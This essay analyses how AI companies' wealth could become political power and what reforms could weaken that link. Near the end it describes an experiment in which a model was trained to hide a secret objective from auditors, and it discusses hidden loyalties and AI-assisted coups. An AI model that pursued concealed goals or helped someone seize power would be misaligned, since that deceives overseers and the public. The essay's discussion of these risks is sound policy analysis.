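The economic side of this has barely begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American output still goes to labour, and most federal revenue still comes from taxes on individuals. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were together selling about $131 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of US output.

In Hadshar's most extreme case, one AI company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world income, more than any company has now, and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. It would overtake the rest of the world after about 20 years and hold 99% of all income after about 40. If its income doubled every year, those times would fall to 7 and 14 years. Either way, it would need to keep its advantage through many generations of AI models, and so far nobody has kept a lead for more than a few months.

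AI could damage public understanding sooner, because people already ask it for advice. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company's models might subtly favour its interests even if nobody intended them to, and that wealthy groups could use AI to lobby each member of Congress individually. It says nobody knows how well this would work. People might also stop trusting what AI systems say about their own makers. Hadshar worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who may need AI to filter information so they can keep up with events.

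#### Would people let it happen?

Almost everyone, including most of today's rich and powerful people, would lose from extreme power concentration and so has good reason to resist it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their account contains many processes that make the problem worse and almost none that slow it down. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

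The backlash against data centres and the stricter bills in Congress partly support this objection. But Kulveit and colleagues also expected people to resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder over time.

Both could be right at different times. Strikes, protests and votes work best while governments and companies still need the people taking part. If AI replaces much of their work, a movement that could have won in 2026 might be too weak to win ten years later.

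### Whether company influence can be reversed

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. He assumes that governments would restrain AI by banning training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. They would have to find the world's AI chips, gather them into monitored data centres and let other countries check their compliance.

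Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this harder and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' influence; states refusing international inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Society's dependence on AI; chips spread too widely to track |
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

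The ways companies exert influence include lobbying and using AI to persuade people. Barnett cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-written news site that focused on discrediting critics.

Barnett does not argue separately for rating this influence as reversible, but the reason is probably that governments can still impose restraints later. If lobbyists persuade one government not to inspect a data centre, the next government can still inspect it. The spread of a dangerous model is harder to reverse because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

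Past events support the rating. American business lost influence around 1970 and regained it later in the decade, and OpenAI faced a delay in 2026 despite the Brockmans' gifts to Trump's super PAC.

But the effects of company influence may outlast the influence itself. In Barnett's own table, company influence adds to the harm when states refuse inspections, and those refusals can lead to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse.

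Delaying a limit on AI training also makes it harder to enforce. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and lobbying postpones the limit. The next table shows how many of the same chips would later be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time.

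| Delay | If the computing needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| 1 year | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 years | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 years | 1,200 | Less than 1 |

If voters removed the companies' allies after two years, inspectors could probably still find a cluster of 11,000 chips, but they would be unlikely to find every cluster of 28 chips. The sixtyfold figure comes from Barnett's own institute, and neither rate will necessarily continue for four years. Even at the slower rate, a new government would have to inspect many more sites than the old one would have had to.

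The rating also depends on separating companies' influence from society's dependence on AI. Barnett treats them as two problems that worsen each other, but in Lindblom's theory of structural power, dependence is a source of influence. A government can refuse a donor's money much more easily than it can replace a model that runs its computer security. The word "reversible" therefore describes donations and lobbying well but structural power less well, and it would not describe a company that no longer needed voters, workers or officials.

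### Who could use Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company gave it to eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the safety case. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Attackers could use the same ability to break in, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix their software before other companies built similar models.

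In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that the restriction sounded necessary. The results also support the decision. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Releasing the model to everyone straight away would have let criminals find the same flaws.

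Still, a private company had decided who could protect themselves first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, which also included Amazon and Google, both shareholders in Anthropic. No law set out how Anthropic should choose, and organisations it left out had nowhere to appeal. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now had ways to break into almost every well-known software project. The article added that thieves had much more reason to steal the model. Later that month, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

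Anthropic also decided when the restrictions could end. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such abilities generally. By June 12 it had released Fable 5, the version of Mythos with more safeguards. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in between, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that they were good enough.

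#### The government's part

Governments have police, courts and armies, and companies do not, so one might expect a government to win any serious contest with a company quickly. The Mythos case mostly fits that expectation, but the government was late to use its power and improvised when it did.

In mid-April the administration was asking Anthropic to widen its own access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was also drafting guidance that would let agencies get around its own designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Later that month it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials apparently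 feared that more users would slow the government's own work. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

About five weeks later, after further talks with the government, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice the number officials had objected to. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Mythos and Fable were shut down.

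The government could therefore stop Anthropic quickly, partly because the company was American and had told officials what Mythos could do. A developer that kept such a model secret would have received no order. The government could also manage without Anthropic's models for a few weeks because its agencies did not yet rely on them for everything. A state that ran its tax office, hospitals and air defence on one company's AI would find that AI much harder to switch off.

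Private companies still largely control access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. In October, it was still running its own system, with three levels of access for security professionals. Bove reported that Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. Such a scale would be useful, but companies that sell these models would be writing a standard that governments may use to judge them.

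Mythos was a mild case of exclusive access, because Anthropic announced the model, shared it with dozens of organisations and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length would be more worrying if AI research sped up so much that capabilities improved far more in a few months than they do now.

### The danger from governments

Some critics think a government that controls AI is more worrying than a company that does. A president already commands an army and appoints officials, while a company would have to build such power from nothing. Davidson shares part of this concern. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but elected leaders have sometimes dismantled the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. He told AXRP that AI makes this kind of takeover a fair bit more plausible, since a leader could replace reluctant officials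 with AI and deny opponents equally good systems.

Companies can check a leader who would abuse power, as Anthropic showed by keeping its ban on mass surveillance. Hadshar accepts that government oversight of AI companies could make a takeover by a company less likely but abuse by officials more likely. A law that let one official approve every model, and whose decisions no court or legislature could question, might just move unaccountable power from a company to the White House.

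Private power can still do harm, and companies and officials may also work together. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all American AI work under a council of officials and executives. The leading company supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and the advice increasingly favours that company. Each side would normally expose the other's abuses, but here both benefit from keeping quiet. Large political donations could make such a partnership more likely, because donors want favourable treatment and politicians want the donations to continue.

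### One developer or several

The best argument for concentrating AI development is that it could make safety easier to enforce. A single developer would have no domestic rival to compete with, which is why a lone company goes slowly in Gan's model. Officials would need to inspect only one organisation. Fewer people could use a model to make a biological weapon, and guarding one set of trained models is easier than guarding five.

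80,000 Hours accepts these advantages but points out that the struggle to become the only developer could be dangerous, because everyone else would have so much to lose. A lone developer would also be hard to check afterwards, because nobody else would have models good enough to test its models for hidden loyalties and the government would have no other supplier.

| Arrangement | Domestic pressure to hurry | Who could refuse or expose abuse | Main weakness |
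|---|---|---|---|
| One private developer | Low | Staff, and officials if they know enough | The government has no other supplier |
| One government project | Low | Courts, legislators and staff | One leader could control both the army and the best AI |
| Several companies without a common rule | High | Rivals, customers, officials and staff | Companies neglect safety to stay ahead |
| Several companies under a common rule | Lower, if officials enforce it | Rivals, customers, officials, courts and staff | Officials gain power over the whole industry |

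Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless reducing other risks requires it. That seems right while countries can still agree on a common rule, because such a rule could slow the race and leave several developers in place. If they could not agree and the danger became urgent, the case for a single project would be stronger, though foreign competition could still push that project to hurry.

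Governments could also benefit from concentration in the chip supply, even if more than one company develops AI. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which Barnett considers an asset because officials can count the chips as they leave. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would help governments track the chips and enforce a limit on training, but it would also send more business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft and make governments depend even more on the companies that own the chips.

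## Reforms that would weaken the link between AI wealth and power

Reformers could try to break the link between AI wealth and political power in elections, inside the government, in the AI market, or in how people use the most capable models. Election reforms get most of the attention, but the Supreme Court also limits them the most.

### Donor disclosure and coordination rules

A strong disclosure law requires any group that pays for election ads to name the original donors, no matter how many nonprofits or shell companies the money passed through. Arizona voters adopted one in 2022. A federal version could reveal the unnamed donors behind Build American AI and Public First Action.

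Courts are fairly receptive to disclosure laws because they don't stop anyone from speaking, but a law can require too much disclosure. In *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine struck down a state rule that groups buying election ads must name every contributor, even those who gave a few dollars. The judge contrasted it with a Rhode Island law that an appeals court had upheld, which covers only donors of more than $1,000 and lets them keep their money out of election ads. A federal threshold of $10,000 would still cover any donor rich enough to worry a legislator. The DISCLOSE Act would have set that threshold, but it fell short of 60 votes in the Senate in 2022.

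Disclosure can expose donors to retaliation. Public First's donors at OpenAI and Google might stop giving if their employers could find out who they were. Disclosure may also change little, since Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave openly. Publicity helped the industry's opponents in South Carolina, but that was one race in a bad year for Republicans.

Coordination rules limit how outside groups can work with candidates. If a super PAC plans an ad with a candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution, which it caps or forbids. The Supreme Court freed political parties from coordination limits in June 2026, but Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues note in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) that the limits on super PACs and nonprofits still apply. The Campaign Legal Center wants tighter rules and better enforcement. The FEC needs four votes to act and can have no more than three members from one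 party, so it often deadlocks. In 2024 it let campaigns plan door-to-door canvassing with super PACs.

Congress could close that gap, though vague rules might scare candidates away from ordinary conversations with groups that share their views. Tighter rules also wouldn't stop groups from threatening to spend against candidates, since Leading the Future didn't need any candidate's help to spend $8 million against Alex Bores.

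### Caps on super PACs and corporate spending

In November 2024, almost 75% of Maine voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on what anyone may give a political committee for independent spending in state and local races. Under a federal cap of that size, Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future would shrink to $5,000.

The best legal argument for the cap comes from the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, whose group Equal Citizens is defending it in court. Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, argues that a donor to a super PAC can corrupt a candidate even if one accepts that the super PAC's independent spending cannot. A super PAC that made a deal with the candidate would no longer be independent, but a donor can speak to the candidate freely, and could promise the super PAC $10 million in return for a vote. On this view, *Citizens United* did not require the later *SpeechNow*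 ruling, which created super PACs.

The Maine judge, Karen Frink Wolf, accepted that a gift to a super PAC could be part of a corrupt bargain, but she struck down the cap in July 2025. She reasoned that the Supreme Court had found the risk from independent spending too small to justify a limit, and that a gift to the spender is one step further from the candidate. This follows the precedents, but the extra step may mean little in practice, because a candidate who knows that one person supplied most of a super PAC's money may feel indebted to that person.

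An appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*), and had not ruled by early December. A ruling for Maine would conflict with decisions in several other circuits and could bring the question to the Supreme Court, where the current majority seems unlikely to accept the cap. The cap would end the pooling of large gifts, but a donor as rich as Elon Musk could avoid it by buying ads on his own, since individuals may spend without limit.

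#### The Montana and Hawaii laws

Montana and Hawaii are trying to get around *Citizens United* by changing corporate law. States create corporations and decide what powers they have. Supporters argue that if a state never grants a corporation the power to spend on elections, the corporation has no right to do so. They also claim this would end dark money in Montana, because the nonprofits that channel it are corporations too (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

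About 65% of Montana voters approved the idea as Initiative 194 in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). The measure covers companies, nonprofits, trade associations and other "artificial persons", according to the ballot text reproduced in Bolton's *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support* (2026). A violator loses the right to do business in the state, but may regain it by giving up the money and certifying that it complies. The Montana Republican Party's central committee and other groups sued before the results were in, arguing that the measure is vague and restricts speech, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

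Hawaii's governor signed a similar law in May that takes effect on July 1, 2027 (Kelleher, 2026, *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*). A free-market think tank challenged it within weeks (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge*).

One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thought even the current Supreme Court would hesitate to treat corporate law as a First Amendment question. But the Court wrote in *Citizens United* that a state cannot make companies give up free speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation, and in 2012 it struck down an older Montana ban on corporate spending. Federal law also overrides state rules on federal elections, so the new measure might not apply to races for Congress.

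Initiative 194 exempts individuals and political committees. If the courts uphold it, it would stop Meta from financing a super PAC in a Montana race and Anthropic from paying for a ballot campaign there, but Andreessen, Musk and the Brockmans could still spend their own money.

#### The case for leaving money alone

Reaching a large audience almost always costs money, so a limit on spending also limits how much people can say and how many can hear it. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) started from this premise. The sitting legislators who write spending limits are also often the targets of political ads, and they usually need money less than an unknown challenger does.

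Limits would not make influence equal either. Montana's measure exempts news and commentary, as any such law probably must, so a cap could limit how much a billionaire spends on ads without restricting one who, like Musk, owns a social network.

New causes often depend on a few rich backers before they have many supporters. Eugene McCarthy, whose 1968 campaign against the Vietnam War relied on rich backers, was a plaintiff in *Buckley v. Valeo*. Public First raised at least $13 million to defend Bores. It could hardly have done so with a $5,000 cap, and an attack by a single billionaire would have gone largely unanswered. Voters can also ignore the ads, as they did in South Carolina.

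These are strong reasons not to ration political speech. They apply less well to a donor's threat, which may make a legislator drop a bill without giving voters any information. But a law can't remove the power to threaten without also removing the power to speak. Maine's defenders argued that the state may also prevent "dependence corruption", in which officials come to rely on donors instead of voters. Wolf did not decide whether they were right about the Constitution, because the Supreme Court recognises only quid pro quo corruption. Changing that would take different justices or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of 38 states.

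### Public money for campaigns

Governments can offer candidates public money as an alternative to private donations. The Supreme Court allows this if candidates are free to refuse, but in 2011 it stopped Arizona from giving candidates extra money when an opponent or outside group spent heavily. Public funding therefore can't increase automatically to match a super PAC's spending.

New York began matching small gifts to state legislative candidates in 2024. Candidates qualify by raising gifts of $5 to $250 from people in their districts. *Public Campaign Financing Is Already Changing New York Elections* (Moore, 2024) reports that more than 300 joined the first round. The Brennan Center, which supports the programme, found that small donors' share of all funding rose from under 5% to 45%, counting the match, while the share from wealthy people and organisations fell from at least 70% to 38%.

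Much of that change comes from the match itself. If small gifts make up $5 of every $100 and the state matches them ten to one, the state adds $50. Small gifts and their match are then $55 of $150, or 37%, even if nobody gives more. But small donors also responded by giving more than twice as much to candidates in their own districts as in earlier elections.

Seattle sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, by Griffith and Noonen, compared Seattle's council elections with those of other cities in Washington and California. The vouchers raised total contributions by 62% to 100% and the number of donors by 400%, and these increases came entirely from people who gave less than $200. More candidates also ran, according to the University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers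 increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022).

The new donors were not necessarily more representative of the city. *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors* (Yorgason, 2025) found that vouchers did most to mobilise groups that already gave more than their share, including by race, income and age. The vouchers did not drive out big money either. Grimes (2025) found that outside spending grew in Seattle and in comparable cities, with or without public financing.

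Neither programme covers Congress, so Bores could not use New York's match in his House race. The match would have done little to offset the spending against him, since the state gives a state senate candidate at most $375,000 per election, less than 5% of what Leading the Future spent to oppose him. Public financing can help someone run without courting rich donors, but it cannot stop a rich donor from spending against them. Taxpayers can also fairly object to paying for candidates they dislike. New York and Seattle have both kept their programmes, and the Brennan Center's *New York State Budget Fully Funds Small Donor Public Campaign Financing* reports full funding for the state match in 2026.

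### Officials with a stake in AI

Congress could require anyone who sets AI policy to sell their AI investments first. Full-time officials who must sell can usually defer the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Part-time "special government employees" such as David Sacks don't qualify for this deferral, and extending it to them would address much of the complaint that public service costs investors too much. Stakes in start-ups are harder to sell, because an official may find no buyer at a fair price.

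Waivers are the weak point in the present conflict-of-interest rules because an official's own superiors grant them. Congress could ban waivers for holdings above a fixed value, require an outside ethics office to approve the rest, and require public disclosure of the value of what the official keeps. The public would then know whether holdings like Sacks's were worth thousands of dollars or hundreds of millions. These changes would not stop a president from appointing someone who has the same opinions but owns no shares.

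Waiting periods limit movement between government and industry. Most senior officials must already wait a year after leaving before lobbying their old department. Joe Biden's ethics pledge went further, but Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, in the same order that revoked Biden's AI rules. Restrictions like those in the pledge would last longer if Congress wrote them into a statute.

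The best evidence for waiting periods before former officials can lobby is indirect. Lobbyists earn less once the senator they used to work for leaves office, so a longer wait should make a former official's contacts less valuable, because more of them will have left government. Former officials can still advise lobbyists during the wait without contacting the government themselves. Long waits would also discourage engineers a new AI regulator would need from joining it, which is a good reason to apply them mainly to the people who make final decisions.

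Published meeting records would help show whether donors get more access than others. Canada requires lobbyists to report many of their conversations with senior officials every month and to name the officials, whose names American reports leave out. A log of White House visitors would have missed the dinner Andreessen and Horowitz had with Trump at his golf club while he was a candidate, so a useful rule would cover campaigns and private premises. Presidents would probably resist such a rule as an intrusion on confidential advice.

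### Competition and public computing

Antitrust officials can block mergers between leading AI companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 28% of the computing power of the five leading developers, and Anthropic used 19%. If they merged, the concentration index for that group would rise by 1,064 points (2 × 28 × 19), over ten times the increase at which American agencies presume harm. A court would consider sales rather than computing power, but the result would probably be similar.

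Companies can get much of the benefit of a merger without buying another company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its technology. British officials decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it. American agencies could demand advance notice of such deals, but they could not use merger law against a company that grows by building its own data centres, which is how most of the leading AI companies have grown.

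Limiting exclusive contracts is a more promising reform. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that some cloud companies' investments in AI developers required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider that month, and by November OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. A supplier may need a guaranteed customer before it builds a data centre, so a sensible rule would allow long purchase commitments but forbid clauses that stop either side from dealing with the other's rivals.

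Governments can also own computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's largest public AI machines, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. That is enough for universities to test models and study safety, but far too little to compete with the leading AI companies. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Most of the money spent on such machines will go to Nvidia, whoever owns them.

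Without a common rule on how fast developers may move, adding frontier developers could make the race more dangerous. Blocking a merger only preserves an existing developer, and giving outside testers access to public computing adds no new ones. Governments should be more cautious about breaking up a leading company or paying for a new national champion, because either would add a developer to the race.

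### Checks on the most capable models

Forethought recommends that auditors search for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that trained it. An Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), suggests why auditors need this access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. Someone planting a real hidden loyalty would conceal it more carefully, and an auditor whom the company pays may not search thoroughly.

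Forethought also wants companies to secure their systems against their own senior executives, and to share new capabilities with several independent groups so that no small circle has exclusive access. Without capable models and staff who understand them, Congress and the courts would have to rely on the White House's account of what its AI was doing. But giving more people access to a model like Mythos increases the risk of a leak.

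Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to coerce a government or corrupt all its systems at once. But it can weaken a company's power to refuse the government's demands, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would keep the benefits of having several without letting officials choose the company most willing to comply. Forethought adds that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. This matters even with many suppliers, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

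Employees may spot abuse before any auditor does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds it studied at large American companies, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed wider protection for AI workers than SB 53 gives, but Congress has not passed it. Companies worry that staff will leak trade secrets, but a law can protect employees who report to regulators without protecting those who leak to rivals.

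Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It thinks some, such as limits built into the software companies supply to the government, would be harder to remove.

| Reform | Step it would interrupt | Strength of evidence | Who could enact it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming original donors | Hidden election spending | Good that it can reveal donors, weak that it reduces their influence | Congress, states |
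| Stricter coordination rules | Deals between candidates and outside groups | Weak | Congress, the FEC |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs | Pooling of very large gifts | Untested since 2010 | Congress or states, if courts allow it |
| Removing corporations' power to spend | Election spending by companies and nonprofits | Untested | States, if courts allow it |
| Matching funds and vouchers | Candidates' dependence on rich donors | Good for more small donors, mixed for who they are, weak for policy | Congress, states, cities |
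| Divestment and limits on waivers | Officials' private interest in AI policy | Weak | Congress, and partly the president |
| Waiting periods and meeting records | Privileged access to officials | Moderate that access has value, weak that these rules reduce it | Congress, and partly the president |
| Merger control and limits on exclusive deals | Market dominance | Moderate | Antitrust agencies and courts, Congress |
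| Public computing | Dependence on a few companies | Weak at today's scale | Congress, states |
| Outside audits and access for several branches | Secret control of powerful models | Early experiments for audits, none for shared access | Congress, and companies voluntarily |
| Several suppliers, with the same legal limits for all | Government dependence on one company | One case, with mixed results | Congress, government buyers |
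| Protection for whistleblowers | Concealment inside companies | Moderate, from corporate fraud | Congress, states |
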